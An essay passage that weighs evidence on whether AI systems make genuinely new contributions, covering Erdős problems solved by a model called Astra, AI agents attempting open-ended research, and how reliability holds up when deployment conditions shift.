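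Problem 1 concerns sets of *n* different whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two different groups of numbers have the same sum. The powers of two form such a set, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a smaller largest number than 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős asked in 1931 whether *N* must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. In the best known sets, *N* was about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as you like.

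Astra's proof builds a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero, and uses them to construct the sets. Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Matrices and lattices are both old concepts, but their use on this problem is new. A person supplied the lattice version, which Bloom thinks explains the argument best. I would call the proof a high-quality recombination of existing concepts.

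Erdős and two colleagues had suspected the opposite answer to problem 74, so Astra wasn't simply repeating expert opinion. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs, which would be unexpected if Astra had recalled one stored solution.

Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. This proof comes closer to passing the compression test, though the branch already existed. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August drew on recent ideas in the literature without proper citation. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work, and that a small change to a known method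 sometimes solves a famous problem.

They also point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, which is often harder. OpenAI's release may contain some evidence about finding problems. Some of the questions were very specialized or ran against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to that suggestion when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae.

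### Research without a checker

The two conditions can be tested separately in machine learning research, which has a huge literature but no program that can judge the quality of a study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected the results.

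Chollet and colleagues would predict this. The agents could check their engineering by seeing whether the code ran, but they had no comparable way to check whether their research was convincing. Still, there were only two case studies, and the judges had worked on the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger agents may also do better, since the number of Bloom's problems solved rose from none to two in a single generation of models.

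The table sets out what the three positions imply for different kinds of field, in places more bluntly than their supporters put it.

| Kind of field | Marcus in 2018 | Chollet and colleagues | Trust in scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much written, exact checker (formal proofs, much software) | Needs symbolic tools too | Possible now | Possible now |
| Much written, no exact checker (choosing research questions) | Poor | Unreliable until someone builds a checker | Improves with larger models |
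| Little written, quick feedback (an unfamiliar game) | Poor unless it resembles earlier games | Poor | Improves as models learn to experiment |
| Little written, slow or no feedback (a new kind of crisis) | Poor | Out of reach | Improves last |

The positions differ most clearly in the third row. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the position in the last column, unless its training had already covered similar games, which outsiders can't check.

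Many sciences fall between the rows of the table. A laboratory experiment can check an answer, but it may take weeks and cost a lot, so a system can't make hundreds of failed attempts as Astra did. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that drug discovery and similar fields are highly automatable because they are mechanistic. Whether they are depends on how well a simulation can replace the experiment. If the simulation passes one wrong candidate in twenty and right ones are rare, most of the candidates it accepts will be wrong.

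### When conditions change after deployment

A system that predicts illness or manages a warehouse has to work in a world that changes, while a proof stays correct. Marcus warned in 2018 that deep learning assumes a largely stable world. His example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches. It did very well at first, then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can rely on shortcuts that work throughout development, then unexpectedly do badly on real cases. Average scores make this easy to miss. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on familiar cases and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If all its cases were familiar and one in ten is now unfamiliar, its accuracy falls only to about 94%, but it makes about six times as many errors, roughly 85% of them on the unfamiliar cases.

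On the knowledge-coverage view, reliability should fall as conditions move away from the training data, and recover only where the system gets feedback it can use. People who trust scale can reply that broader training leaves fewer unfamiliar cases, and that a system that has learned to investigate can adapt to the rest. The solved Erdős problems do little to settle this disagreement, because a failed attempt at such a problem costs some money and harms nobody, while a deployed system often has one chance and may not find out that it was wrong.

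Developers can test this by training a system on data up to a certain date, then testing it on what happened afterwards. They repeat this for several dates to see how quickly its accuracy decays. Epoch AI plans something similar for its benchmark, by removing problems solved before a model's training data ends. Such a test covers only the kinds of change that have already happened, so a system could pass it every year and still fail when a new kind of change occurs.
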